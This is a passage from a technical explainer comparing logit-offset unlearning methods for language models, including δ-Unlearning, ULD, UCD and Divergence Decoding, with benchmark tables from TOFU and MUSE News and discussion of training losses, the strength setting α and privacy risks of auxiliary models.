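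After that, only the small model has to run. The preprint reports training on a single A100 graphics processor with LoRA, which updates small added matrices instead of all the weights. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, the paper that introduced ULD, also tested δ-Unlearning. Its version ran out of memory on two A100s and needed four, perhaps because it kept the frozen models loaded.

Huang and colleagues list privacy among the method's advantages, since the finished system does not explicitly store the sensitive data. The two copies of the small model could still reveal it. If training has worked by lowering the score for "Baku", then that word is likely to have one of the most negative offsets after a question about the novelist's birthplace. Anyone who can run both copies could look for the answer among those offsets, and Huang and colleagues do not test for this.

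### The training objectives

Step 4 works with any unlearning loss, and Huang and colleagues try four. The simplest, gradient ascent, starts from the ordinary training loss for an answer y of l tokens to a question q:

L = −(1/l) · Σ log E(y_t | q, y_1 … y_(t−1)), summed over t = 1 to l.

Gradient ascent raises L, whereas normal training lowers it to make the answer more probable. Gradient ascent uses only the forget set, so no term in its objective preserves other knowledge.

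Gradient difference adds that protection. It raises the loss on the forget set and lowers the same loss on the retain set, so the trainer minimises −L_forget + L_retain.

KL minimization also raises the loss on the forget set, but its second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the system's predictions before and after unlearning, usually on retain-set text. In δ-Unlearning, the system before unlearning is the target, so this term penalises any offset that changes the target's predictions on that text. It preserves the probabilities of all tokens, whereas gradient difference uses only the probability of the reference answer.

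Data relabeling replaces the answers in the forget set with refusals such as "I don't have that information" and then trains normally. It is the only one of the four methods that does not explicitly lower the probability of the original answer.

### The TOFU experiment

The target was Llama-2-13B-chat, trained on all 200 invented authors, and the auxiliaries were two copies of Llama-2-7B-chat. The task was to forget 10 authors and keep the other 190. Huang and colleagues set α to 1 and trained for five epochs (passes through the data) with 32 examples per update. For comparison, they applied each objective directly to the 13B model's weights.

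Every method can forget more if it is allowed to damage the model more, so the researchers adjusted each learning rate until ROUGE on the forget set roughly matched the retrained model's 38.9. They did not match on forget quality because the retrained model scores a perfect 1.0 by definition, and no method comes near that. The May 2025 journal version added the columns for forget quality and model utility. All figures except forget quality are scores out of 100.

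| | Forget set: ROUGE | Forget set: answer probability | Forget quality (p-value) | Retained authors: ROUGE | Real authors: ROUGE | World facts: ROUGE | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 95.6 | 98.3 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ | 96.3 | 85.2 | 87.7 | 62.1 |
| Retrained model | 38.9 | 15.2 | 1.0 | 95.8 | 89.5 | 85.5 | 62.9 |
| Gradient ascent, direct | 38.8 | 3.4 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 51.2 | 52.3 | 80.2 | 32.7 |
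| Gradient ascent, δ-Unlearning | 38.6 | 15.2 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 41.0 | 75.0 | 82.1 | 48.6 |
| Gradient difference, direct | 38.9 | 2.1 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 56.8 | 61.4 | 80.4 | 51.4 |
| Gradient difference, δ-Unlearning | 38.1 | 6.2 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 53.4 | 60.6 | 83.2 | 50.5 |
| KL minimization, direct | 39.8 | 3.1 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 53.0 | 55.8 | 83.3 | 33.5 |
| KL minimization, δ-Unlearning | 39.6 | 14.1 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 46.1 | 80.4 | 84.9 | 50.4 |
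| Data relabeling, direct | 38.1 | 92.5 | 6.6 × 10⁻¹² | 85.0 | 82.5 | 87.7 | 56.1 |
| Data relabeling, δ-Unlearning | 36.3 | 91.5 | 3.0 × 10⁻¹³ | 72.4 | 78.7 | 86.9 | 58.6 |

δ-Unlearning does best on knowledge far from the forget set. With gradient ascent it scores 75.0 on real authors, against 52.3 for direct fine-tuning, and with KL minimization the gap is slightly larger. It also over-unlearns less. Direct gradient ascent pushes the forgotten answers down to a probability of 3.4%, while δ-Unlearning leaves them at 15.2%, the same as the retrained model, although nobody tuned it for that.

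On the retained authors, the offset method does worse than direct fine-tuning under all four objectives. With gradient ascent, its ROUGE score on them is 41.0, against 51.2 for direct fine-tuning. The retrained model scores 38.9 on authors absent from its training data, which suggests that the system's answers about the 190 authors it should remember are hardly better than those of a model never trained on them. The probability of the correct answers also falls, from 97.9% to 26.1%. Using this method to make a chatbot forget one novel would risk removing much of its knowledge of similar novels.

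Model utility obscures this loss. Under gradient ascent, δ-Unlearning scores 48.6 and direct fine-tuning scores 32.7. Almost all of that gap comes from one of the nine numbers in the harmonic mean, the answer probability on retained authors, which is 26.1% for δ-Unlearning and 8.0% for direct fine-tuning. If direct fine-tuning had scored 26.1% on that measure and its other eight scores had not changed, its utility would have been about 48.

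During training, scores on the retained authors fell early, along with those on the forget set. Scores on real authors fell next, and those on world facts dropped only slightly near the end. While forgetting was mild, direct fine-tuning kept more of the other knowledge than δ-Unlearning, which did better only at stronger levels of forgetting. Huang and colleagues varied α after training and found that the value used in training worked best.

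δ-Unlearning preserved general ability better than direct fine-tuning on ARC, a test of school science questions. The target scored 44.0 before unlearning. With KL minimization, it scored 43.7 after δ-Unlearning and 39.2 after direct fine-tuning. Results on three other tests of common sense and science (HellaSwag, WinoGrande and OpenBookQA) mostly differed by a point or two. Differences that small mean little, because the retrained model differs from the original by 1.6 points on OpenBookQA.

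δ-Unlearning has the better forget quality with three of the four objectives, but even its best p-value, 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, is thousands of times below the usual threshold of 0.05. The test easily tells every one of these systems from the retrained model. *Revisiting the Past* (2025), a study of another unlearning method, moved forget quality to its appendix because the measure is very sensitive and often gives tiny values. The ranking in this column is therefore weak evidence, although the failure to match the retrained model is clear.

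### Refusals that leave the answer in place

Data relabeling scores best on utility, yet the answers it was meant to forget keep a probability above 90%. This can happen even if the system rarely begins those answers, because the measure averages over all the tokens in an answer. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens and the system gives the first one only 20%, because it now prefers to begin a refusal. If each of the other 19 tokens still gets 99% once the answer has begun, the length-adjusted probability is 91%. The training would have changed little more than the first word, and a user could recover the answer by sampling several replies or getting the system to start it correctly.

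The ROUGE score is misleading here too. A refusal shares almost no words with the reference answer, and models trained to refuse in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* scored about 1 to 4 on TOFU's forget sets. The system's average of 36.3 probably means that it refuses some questions and answers others in full. If refusals score 3 and intact answers 96, more than a third of the forget-set questions still get the memorised answer. By the same arithmetic, the system refuses about a quarter of the questions about retained authors. Matching the retrained model's ROUGE is a fair way to compare methods that make answers wrong, but not methods that replace answers with refusals.

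### Smaller auxiliaries

A 7B auxiliary is more than half the size of a 13B target. For the journal version, Huang and colleagues added a test on a Qwen2.5-7B target with smaller auxiliaries of 3, 1.5 and 0.5 billion parameters, all trained with gradient ascent.

| | Forget set: ROUGE | Forget set: answer probability | Forget set: truth ratio | Forget quality (p-value) | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
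| Retrained model | 37.2 | 11.6 | 57.7 | 1.0 | 58.8 |
| Direct fine-tuning | 37.4 | 4.1 | 50.1 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 37.8 |
| 3B auxiliaries | 37.3 | 37.0 | 46.7 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 52.2 |
| 1.5B auxiliaries | 36.9 | 17.5 | 49.9 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 49.1 |
| 0.5B auxiliaries | 37.0 | 14.7 | 43.8 | 4.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 48.8 |

All three pairs, even the one with one-fourteenth of the target's parameters, reach the intended ROUGE and keep more utility than direct fine-tuning. But direct fine-tuning has the better forget quality and truth ratio, the reverse of the Llama result. The 3B pair keeps the most utility but also leaves the forgotten answers at 37.0%, three times the retrained model's figure, so it may keep more utility partly because it forgets less. Huang and colleagues suggest that weak auxiliaries behave differently from the target during unlearning, which would explain the poor result at 0.5B but not why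 the 1.5B pair has better forget quality than the 3B pair.

### A loss without a limit

*Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* criticizes how δ-Unlearning trains its small model. The loss that gradient ascent raises has no maximum. For Baku, the loss starts at 0.07, when the probability is 93.6%, and reaches 3.4 at the retrained model's probability of 3.5%. Nothing in the objective stops training there, and the loss keeps growing as the probability falls, reaching 13.8 at one in a million. According to *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026), a model can keep raising the loss by lowering the correct token's logit or by boosting other tokens, and boosting them without limit can produce gibberish.

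Freezing the target does not prevent this, because training can make the trainable copy's logits arbitrarily large, and a large enough offset overwhelms the target's logits. At α = 1, gradient ascent pushes down the trainable copy's logit for the correct token with a gradient of size 1 − E(y). For Baku, this is 0.064 at the start and 0.965 once the probability has fallen to 3.5%, so the push is 15 times as strong when it should stop.

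Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, identified the same problem in ordinary gradient ascent. When they ran it on TOFU with 10 authors to forget, model utility soon dropped to zero, and forget quality improved briefly before it collapsed too. They attribute this to a gradient that does not shrink after an answer is forgotten, so that the model can drift away at a constant speed. Their alternative, NPO, minimises

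(2/β) · log(1 + r^β),

where r is the answer's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning, and β is a positive setting. This loss cannot go below zero. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β), a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer fades. With β = 1, the push on Baku at 3.5% would be about 0.07 instead of 0.965, roughly what it was at the start. As β approaches zero, NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

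*Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* tested the objection on δ-Unlearning itself, with the same number of authors to forget and a 7B model as both target and auxiliary. Its "Offset" rows give the results for δ-Unlearning, and the other rows give the results for methods that change the target's weights. Both objectives include a KL term on the retain set.

| | Forget set: ROUGE | Retained authors: ROUGE | Model utility | Forget quality (p-value) |
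|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 39.3 | 98.1 | 0.62 | 1.0 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 20.3 | 29.2 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Offset, gradient ascent + KL | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 10⁻⁴ |
| NPO + KL | 24.2 | 40.2 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Offset, NPO + KL | 37.3 | 40.9 | 0.59 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Gradient ascent made the system useless in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, whereas Huang and colleagues got a utility of 50.4 out of 100 with the same kind of objective. The training schedules probably explain much of the difference. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* used a fixed learning rate for up to ten epochs, about 70 updates on this forget set, while Huang and colleagues tuned the rate and stopped after five epochs, about 35 updates. On the smallest forget set, where ten epochs take only about 20 updates, the re-implemented method kept a utility of 0.52, which is consistent with the model drifting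 further with each update.

The choice of epoch also worked against δ-Unlearning. For every method, the ULD paper reports the epoch with the highest forget quality, regardless of utility. The collapsed system's p-value of 10⁻⁴ is higher than the 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ of Huang and colleagues' working system, so this rule could select a collapsed epoch over a usable one. No one could check the re-implementation against the original code, because in October 2024 the δ-Unlearning repository, luka-group's *Delta-Unlearning* (2024), held only a readme and a licence.

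These results show how much δ-Unlearning depends on stopping in time, though they don't prove that it must collapse. Huang and colleagues knew where to stop because they had the retrained model's ROUGE score, which someone with a real deletion request does not have. Default settings are a poor substitute for that score. *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (2026) ran plain gradient ascent on the target's weights with a standard configuration and got an average forget quality of about 10⁻⁸⁹. A developer who uses δ-Unlearning should save the trainable copy every few updates and test each version on material closely related to the forget set, because damage appears there first.

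A bounded loss makes it less critical when training stops, but it doesn't make the system selective. In the table, NPO kept the offset system from collapsing, but ROUGE was only slightly higher on retained authors (40.9) than on forgotten ones (37.3). Bounded objectives can also destroy a model's utility. In *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026), training Llama-3.1-8B to answer "I don't know", with a KL penalty, left the model with a utility of 74 out of 100 on the smallest forget set and 0 on the middle one. Another variant of the same relabeling stayed above 72 on all three sets, so the term that protects other knowledge matters as much as the one that removes it.

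The ULD paper's second objection to that protective term is that a retain set is only a small sample of everything a model should remember, so training may preserve the sample while the model forgets the rest. Huang and colleagues' figures partly support this. When they switched δ-Unlearning from gradient ascent to gradient difference, which trains on retained authors, ROUGE on those authors rose from 41.0 to 53.4, but on real authors it fell from 75.0 to 60.6. KL minimization improved both, to 46.1 and 80.4, and also gave the best forget quality in the Llama experiment. It is the most sensible of the four objectives to try first, though it still falls far short of the retrained model because it loses half its ROUGE score on the authors it was supposed to keep.

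## Training small models to remember the data, then subtracting them

δ-Unlearning depends on stopping at the right moment, because a loss that rewards forgetting has no natural end. Several other methods avoid this problem by training a small model to remember the forget set and then subtracting what it has learned. That takes only ordinary training, in which the loss cannot fall below zero and the push on the model fades as it learns. Take a small model that gives Baku, Paris and Rome equal probability. Ordinary training raises its logit for Baku with a gradient of size 1 − B(v), which is 0.67 at the start and 0.035 once the model gives Baku 96.5%. Gradient ascent on the combined output behaved the opposite way, pushing harder as Baku faded.

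*Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* objects that a retain set covers only a sample of what a large model should keep. Training a small model only to remember the forget set also avoids this problem, because all other knowledge stays in the frozen target and the small model doesn't have to preserve it. The difficulty is instead to keep the offset close to zero on every text unrelated to the forget set.

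### The reinforced model of "Who's Harry Potter"

The idea predates δ-Unlearning. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make Llama-2-7B forget the Harry Potter novels. They explained that training against the text works badly because most words in a novel are predictable from ordinary English. If a character says "Hello. My name is" and the next word is "Harry", a penalty on "Harry" mostly damages the model's ability to complete ordinary introductions. Penalties can also fail to suppress what the model learned from the novels. When asked for Harry's two best friends, the model gave almost all the probability to "Ron" or "Hermione", so penalizing "Ron" would simply make "Hermione" more likely.

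Training the model further on the novels was easy by comparison. After three passes through the books and a million tokens of synthetic text about them, this "reinforced" model completed even a neutral prompt like "His best friends were" with names from the series. Any token whose score had risen was probably connected to the novels. With r(v) for the reinforced model's logits, Eldan and Russinovich estimated what an uninformed model would predict as

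t(v) − α · max(r(v) − t(v), 0),

with α = 5. Apart from the clipping at zero, this is the offset formula with the reinforced model as the informed auxiliary and the target itself as the uninformed one.

This design is weak because the target has already learned the novels so well that more training may hardly change its scores. Suppose further training raises the logit for Baku only from 5 to 5.2. Even at α = 5, the formula lowers the logit by just 1, and Baku still has a probability of 84%.

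Eldan and Russinovich got around this by changing the text. They had GPT-4 list about 1,500 names and expressions specific to the novels and a generic replacement for each, so that "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy" and "Ron" became "Tom". They then ran the original model on the translated text and used its logits in place of t(v) in the formula, as a substitute for the logits of a model that had not been trained on the novels.

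"Who's Harry Potter?" applied the formula to the text of the books rather than during generation. It took the highest-scoring token at each position as a new training label, then fine-tuned the target on these labels for about 150 updates. On 300 prompts designed to draw out knowledge of the series, a score for familiarity with it fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell only from 57.7% to 55.7%. The new model still listed Hogwarts when asked for famous fictional schools. Without the translation step, subtracting the reinforced model reduced familiarity only modestly, and the method failed on prompts as simple as the one about Harry's best friends. Subtracting an informed model helps little if the model it is subtracted from has learned the same data.

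### ULD's single assistant

ULD (Unlearning from Logit Difference) does without a reference model. It trains one small model, the assistant, and subtracts its logits directly:

t(v) − α · b(v).

This is the two-model formula with an uninformed model that gives every token the same logit. To leave other knowledge alone, the assistant's own logits must be flat on any text outside the forget set, because subtracting the same number from every logit changes nothing. The training loss therefore has two parts:

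L = L_forget + β · L_uniform.

L_forget is the ordinary loss on the forget set. L_uniform is −(1/V) · Σ log B(v), summed over the V vocabulary tokens and averaged over positions in the retain set. Its minimum is log V, about 10.4 for Llama 2's 32,000 tokens, which it reaches when all tokens are equally probable. Both losses have a lower bound. In the running example, a well-trained assistant has logits of 4, 0 and 0 for the forgotten novelist's birthplace and 0, 0 and 0 for a retained author's. Subtracting them lowers Baku's logit by 4 for the novelist and changes nothing for the retained author.

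The assistant reuses part of the target and has 1.3 billion parameters, but training adjusts only about 20 million of them. On two A100 processors, an epoch took less than a third as long as one with NPO, the fastest rival with comparable forgetting. The table shows the TOFU results from *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* for a 7B target, alongside those of the rival with the highest forget quality on each forget set. "GD" stands for ordinary training on the retain set.

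| Authors to forget | Method | Forget quality (p-value) | Forget set: ROUGE | Retained authors: ROUGE | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Retrained model | 1.0 | 37.6 | 98.5 | 0.62 |
| 2 | ULD | 0.99 | 40.7 | 98.3 | 0.62 |
| 2 | NPO | 0.66 | 39.2 | 62.8 | 0.52 |
| 10 | Retrained model | 1.0 | 39.3 | 98.1 | 0.62 |
| 10 | ULD | 0.73 | 41.2 | 93.4 | 0.62 |
| 10 | NPO | 0.68 | 15.9 | 24.6 | 0.19 |
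| 20 | Retrained model | 1.0 | 39.8 | 98.2 | 0.62 |
| 20 | ULD | 0.48 | 42.6 | 85.9 | 0.62 |
| 20 | NPO + GD | 0.29 | 25.7 | 41.1 | 0.53 |

ULD's p-value of 0.48 for forgetting 20 authors is better evidence than its 0.99 for forgetting two, because it comes from 400 questions rather than 40. The claim that ULD loses no utility needs a qualification. When it forgets 20 authors, its ROUGE score on the retained authors is 12 points below the retrained model's, and this gap is not reflected in the utility figure. The other methods were also at a disadvantage because they all ran at one fixed learning rate.

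### The extra data that ULD needs

*Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* includes an ablation that contradicts its claim that flipping the direction of training is all that is needed. The assistant also trained on paraphrases of the forget set, which it had to learn, and on made-up versions of the forget set with wrong answers, on which its output had to be flat. The results for 20 authors were as follows.

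| Extra training data | Forget quality (p-value) | Forget set: ROUGE | Retained authors: ROUGE | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁷ | 13.7 | 34.1 | 0.53 |
| Wrong answers | 10⁻⁹ | 43.8 | 84.1 | 0.63 |
| Paraphrases | 0.51 | 12.7 | 72.3 | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.52 | 42.4 | 86.4 | 0.62 |

Without either kind of extra data, ULD was no better on retained authors than the re-implemented δ-Unlearning with NPO, which scored 34.8. The reversed objective made training stable, but ULD needed the extra data to forget only the targeted authors.

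The wrong answers probably help with the problem that Eldan and Russinovich described. An assistant trained on "The novelist was born in Baku" learns the wording as well as the city, so subtracting it penalises "was born in" along with "Baku". That would explain a ROUGE of about 13 on the forget set, when a model with no knowledge of these authors scores 39.8. A wrong answer uses the same wording with a different city. If the assistant's predictions have to be flat on that answer, the shared wording loses most of its score, while the correct city keeps more of its score.

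Training the assistant on paraphrases raised forget quality from nearly zero to about 0.5, perhaps partly because forget quality is based on truth ratios, which are computed from a paraphrase and false answers. Subtracting an assistant that has learned only the original wording does little to lower the target's probability for the paraphrase. Training on paraphrases and wrong answers thus exposes the assistant to the kind of text used in the test. This training is still sensible, since real users will not phrase their questions the way the forget set does.

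Adding the same data to the rival methods made them worse, and *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* presents this as proof that the data alone does not explain ULD's lead. The control is weak because ULD uses the wrong answers in the retain set as examples of what its assistant should not learn, whereas a method that protects the retain set ends up protecting those answers.

Two other results suggest that ULD can remove too much. In a test of removing real knowledge about Isaac Newton, the system replied after ten epochs that he was a fictional character. No retrained model would say so, and a user might believe it. In another test, on a Mistral model fine-tuned on passages from the Harry Potter novels, ULD kept average accuracy on six general tests at 66.9%, the same as before unlearning, while the best rival method lowered it to 61.8%. But with ULD the model's ROUGE score on continuations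 of the novels was 4.6, about half the 9.0 it had scored before it was fine-tuned on them.

### Pairing an informed model with an uninformed one

UCD and Divergence Decoding keep the full formula, t(v) + α · [a(v) − b(v)], and train both auxiliaries with the ordinary loss. A developer starts with two copies of a small model whose training data excluded the forget set. The developer trains one copy on data that includes the forget set to get the informed model b, and the other on the retain set to get the uninformed model a.

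The second model removes the need for wrong answers and a uniform target. If the informed model gives "in" a logit of 6 after "was born", the uninformed one also gives it roughly 6, and subtracting them leaves roughly zero. Only tokens on which the training data made a difference remain in the offset. The method therefore depends heavily on the choice of training data, because any difference between the two sets affects the offset, even if it is unrelated to the forget set.

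Suriyakumar and colleagues trained UCD's informed model on the forget set alone. Merchant and Levy did the same for MUSE News, where they fine-tuned two copies of a 1.3B model for ten epochs at a learning rate that roughly halved the loss. For TOFU, they trained the informed model on both the forget set (20 authors) and the retain set (180 authors). If it had seen only the 20, it would have had a ninth as much training as its partner, and the offset would have reflected that difference in training as much as the forgotten authors.

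Using separate training sets can also change the target's answers about retained authors. Suppose a retained author was born in Rome. The uninformed model was trained on the retained authors and has logits of 0, 0 and 4 for Baku, Paris and Rome. An informed model trained only on the forgotten authors has 0, 0 and 0. The offset then adds 4 to Rome, although the question is unrelated to the forget set. If the target had learned this author poorly and gave Rome only 42%, the offset would raise it to 98%. An informed model trained on both sets would also have logits of 0, 0 and 4, so the offset would correctly be zero.

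Training the informed model on both sets also matches the real situation more closely. The target was trained on all the data and the retrained model on all but the forget set, so the small pair should differ in the same way. A developer who has the retain set should train the informed model on both sets, and should start the two small models from the same checkpoint and use the same training settings. Training on the forget set alone takes less compute, and is a safer substitute when the two sets are similar in size and kind, like the randomly divided BBC articles in MUSE.

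### UCD on news articles

Suriyakumar and colleagues tested UCD on MUSE News with Llama-2-13B as the target and two 7B auxiliaries. The figures are averages over three runs at α = 1. "NPO + retain" applies NPO to the target's weights, with additional training on the retain set.

| | Verbatim memorization | PrivLeak (%) | Knowledge, forget set | Knowledge, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 20.99 | 0 | 38.08 | 46.15 |
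| UCD | 20.5 | 9.55 | 36.38 | 43.87 |
| NPO + retain | 1.02 | 64.58 | 28.78 | 34.27 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 58.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient difference | 0 | −23.41 | 0 | 0 |

UCD comes close to the retrained model in every column, unlike any of the weight-changing methods. It cut the target's verbatim memorization score to 20.5, from 57.0 with an offset too weak to have much effect. The knowledge test is less demanding because there is little to remove. The nearly unadjusted target scored 44.3 on the forget set, only about 6 points above the retrained model. UCD's PrivLeak score is outside the accepted range of ±5%, but it varied by 6.65 points between runs, so the true value could be within that range.

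In one example from the TOFU experiments, researchers asked for the name of an author born in Baku. The target model gave the name it had learned, Elvin Mammadov. The retrained model gave a made-up name, Leyla Qasimova, and so did the UCD system. This is a single, selected example, but matching a retrained model's wrong answer is a better sign of successful unlearning than a refusal or nonsense.

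### Better than retraining?

Suriyakumar and colleagues also say that UCD had higher model utility on TOFU than the retrained model, and that the advantage was larger when the target had 70 billion parameters. They attribute this to contrastive decoding, which earlier work had found to improve the quality of generated text, but their detailed scores suggest a different explanation.

In the tables for the 13B target, a row labelled "Baseline" appears to be the retrained model, since it has a ROUGE of 40.3 on the authors to be forgotten. With 20 authors to forget, it scores only 41.3 on the retained authors, which a retrained model should have learned thoroughly. The 13B model that Huang and colleagues retrained scored 95.8 on them. The model that UCD outperformed therefore seems to have learned very little from its retain set.

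UCD scored 53.9 on the same authors, with a spread of 19.5 points over the three runs, so the lead of 12.6 points is smaller than the spread. With 10 authors to forget, the score was 62.6 and the spread 19.9. The average probability of the correct answers rose from 33.3% to 64.5%, with a spread of 25.1 points. One would expect such a gain from auxiliaries trained on separate sets, because the uninformed small model was trained on the retained authors and its partner was not. The offset therefore passes on information that the large model had not learned. Better prose would not raise the probability of correct answers about invented people this much.

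That poorly trained model also weakens UCD's forget quality result on TOFU, because forget quality measures the distance to it. A p-value above 0.05 shows a close match to a model that had learned few of the authors, which is less than the benchmark is meant to show. The MUSE results do not have this problem, because the retrained model there scores best on the retain set, with UCD slightly below it.

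### When every small model has seen the data

Every available small model may have already learned data from a famous novel. If both auxiliary models learned this data before fine-tuning, the offset shrinks for the same reason as in "Who's Harry Potter".

Suriyakumar and colleagues propose bootstrapping, in which the developer applies an existing unlearning method to make a stand-in for the uninformed model, then uses that stand-in in the formula. For each benchmark, they chose the method that performed best, which was NPO with or without training on the retain set. On TOFU, they report a better trade-off between forgetting and utility than the stand-in achieved alone.

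The MUSE News results do not support the same conclusion. NPO with retain training scored 34.27 on retained knowledge alone and 28.09 inside UCD. Knowledge of the forget set fell from 28.78 to 25.53, although it was already well below the retrained model's 38.08. Both scores therefore moved further from the standard, and PrivLeak stayed at about 64%. An offset cannot easily correct a reference model that has already forgotten too much. A variant of UCD that only lowers token scores did better, with 39.27 on retained knowledge, but its PrivLeak was still 60%.

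Bootstrapping also brings back the problem these methods set out to avoid, since someone has to train a model to forget and decide when to stop. Suriyakumar and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they used gradient ascent or gradient difference as the stand-in. Where a clean model is essential and none exists, training a small one from scratch on filtered text would be more dependable. For texts with many distinctive names, the translation trick of Eldan and Russinovich is an option that needs less compute.

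### Comparing the methods on one benchmark

Merchant and Levy ran the broadest comparison. Their target model was Llama-3.1-8B, trained on all 200 TOFU authors, and the task was to forget 20 of them. They used OpenUnlearning's aggregate score, in which a higher memorization score means more forgetting.

| | Aggregate | Memorization | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
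| Retrained model | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| Divergence Decoding, linear | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Divergence Decoding, rank | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| NPO | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Gradient difference | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| "Who's Harry Potter" | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.94 |
| ULD | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| δ-Unlearning | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.13 |

The linear version, which adds the graded offset, is within 0.03 of the retrained model on all three component scores. The rank version, which suppresses a fixed number of tokens at each step, has the highest aggregate score, but it forgets much more than retraining would, which lowers its privacy score. The linear version is therefore the better choice for imitating the retrained model.

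ULD lost more than half its utility here, although its own paper reported no loss on TOFU. Its privacy score of 0.39 is also practically the same as the untouched target's. The target model was different, and ULD depends heavily on paraphrases and wrong answers, so an imperfect reconstruction of that data could account for much of the gap. Xie and colleagues also got poor results from ULD when they tested it against CBD. Until someone with no stake in a rival method reproduces the original figures, the safest reading is that ULD can work very well but is difficult to set up. δ-Unlearning forgot thoroughly but lost nearly all its utility, which is consistent with its instability under other researchers' settings.

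The reliability of the ranking depends partly on how well each method was tuned. Merchant and Levy tuned the rival methods more thoroughly than *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* did. They tried eight learning rates and one to ten epochs for the methods based on fine-tuning and distillation, and varied the main settings of several others. Still, they developed one of the methods and decided how to run all of them. They also report Divergence Decoding at its best strength, α = 1.5. At α = 1, the same system had an aggregate score of 0.59, below NPO. Finding the best setting by this aggregate requires the privacy score, which in turn requires a retrained model.

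The auxiliaries give Divergence Decoding a larger advantage. They are published 1B models, one trained on all 200 authors and the other on only the 180 to be retained. The second, the uninformed auxiliary, is therefore a small retrained model that has seen the complete retain set. On TOFU this set has 3,600 questions, so training on it takes very little compute. For a commercial model, the retain set would be nearly the entire training corpus. A developer would have to use a sample of it, or a small public model whose training data happened to exclude the forget set, and the TOFU result does not show how much worse the offset would then be.

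Divergence Decoding's lead is much narrower on MUSE News, where it was only marginally better than the strongest rivals at removing knowledge and less effective against verbatim memorization. Merchant and Levy suggest that simple filters and classifiers do well at stopping a model from repeating known text, while auxiliary models are more useful for complicated questions. A publisher concerned only with word-for-word copying may not need a trained pair of auxiliary models.

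*A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2025), published before Divergence Decoding, rated contrastive decoding as medium for utility, medium for robust forgetting and low for efficiency, with ULD as the example. The efficiency rating is low because of the extra models. ULD trains quickly, but its small model has to run again for every token the system writes.

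### A small model that has memorised the data

Ordinary training makes better use of the forget set than training to forget, but the resulting model can reproduce that data. Huang and colleagues object to in-context unlearning, which steers a model through examples in its prompt, because the system has to store sensitive information to run. The same objection applies to ULD, UCD and Divergence Decoding, because each needs its informed model for as long as the offset is in use.

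Of these models, ULD's assistant would reveal the most if it leaked. It has learned the facts in several wordings, so it should answer reworded questions too. Its output is supposed to be flat on everything else, so someone could feed it a list of names, see which ones produce sharp peaks, and learn who had asked for deletion as well as what they wanted deleted. UCD's informed model is similarly concentrated on the forget set. The informed model that Divergence Decoding uses on TOFU covers both forgotten and retained authors, so it is less revealing by itself, but comparing it with its uninformed partner would show which authors were forgotten.

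δ-Unlearning is safer in this respect, though by less than its privacy claim suggests, because its offsets could still give an answer away.

The frozen target contains the data under all four methods, including δ-Unlearning. If the small models are on the same servers as the target and under the same controls, an intruder who can reach them can probably reach the target too. The small models add the most risk when they are sent elsewhere, for instance to a customer who can use the target only through an API. A model with one billion parameters is also much easier to copy than one with seventy billion.

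The informed model also keeps an extra copy of the data, which makes it an awkward answer to a deletion request. Suriyakumar and colleagues warn against presenting their method, UCD, as permanent deletion. A published novel is not secret, but its copyright holder may object to the extra copy. For medical records or private correspondence, a provider that insists on using an offset has reason to accept δ-Unlearning's weaker results, or to delete the informed model after distilling the adjusted output into the target model.

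## Setting the strength and form of the adjustment

After training the auxiliary models, a developer has to choose α. In the example of the novelist's birthplace, the small models supply an offset of −4 for Baku and 0 for the other two cities. The retrained model would give Baku a probability of 3.5%.

| α | Baku | Paris | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.6% | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
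| 1 | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| 1.5 | 3.5% | 70.5% | 25.9% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 73% | 27% |

At α = 1.5, the system reproduces the retrained model exactly. At α = 2, it unlearns too much and gives Baku a seventh of the probability it should have.

The right α is 1.5 because the small models supply only two-thirds of the change that the target needs, −4 out of −6. Suriyakumar and colleagues prove the general rule that if the small models' offset is m times the needed change for every token, then α = 1/m recovers the retrained model. They accept that real offsets are less regular, and suggest an α between 1/c₂ and 1/c₁ if the ratio varies between c₁ and c₂.

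Suppose the small models supply an offset of −5 where −6 is needed for a second novelist, also born in Baku. The best α for her is 1.2. At that strength the first novelist's birthplace keeps a probability of 10.8%, three times too high, while at 1.5 the second novelist's drops to 0.8%. The same α applies to every token of every answer, so it can only be right on average. The best α also depends on the size of the auxiliaries, so it must be tuned again when they change.

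### What happens as α rises

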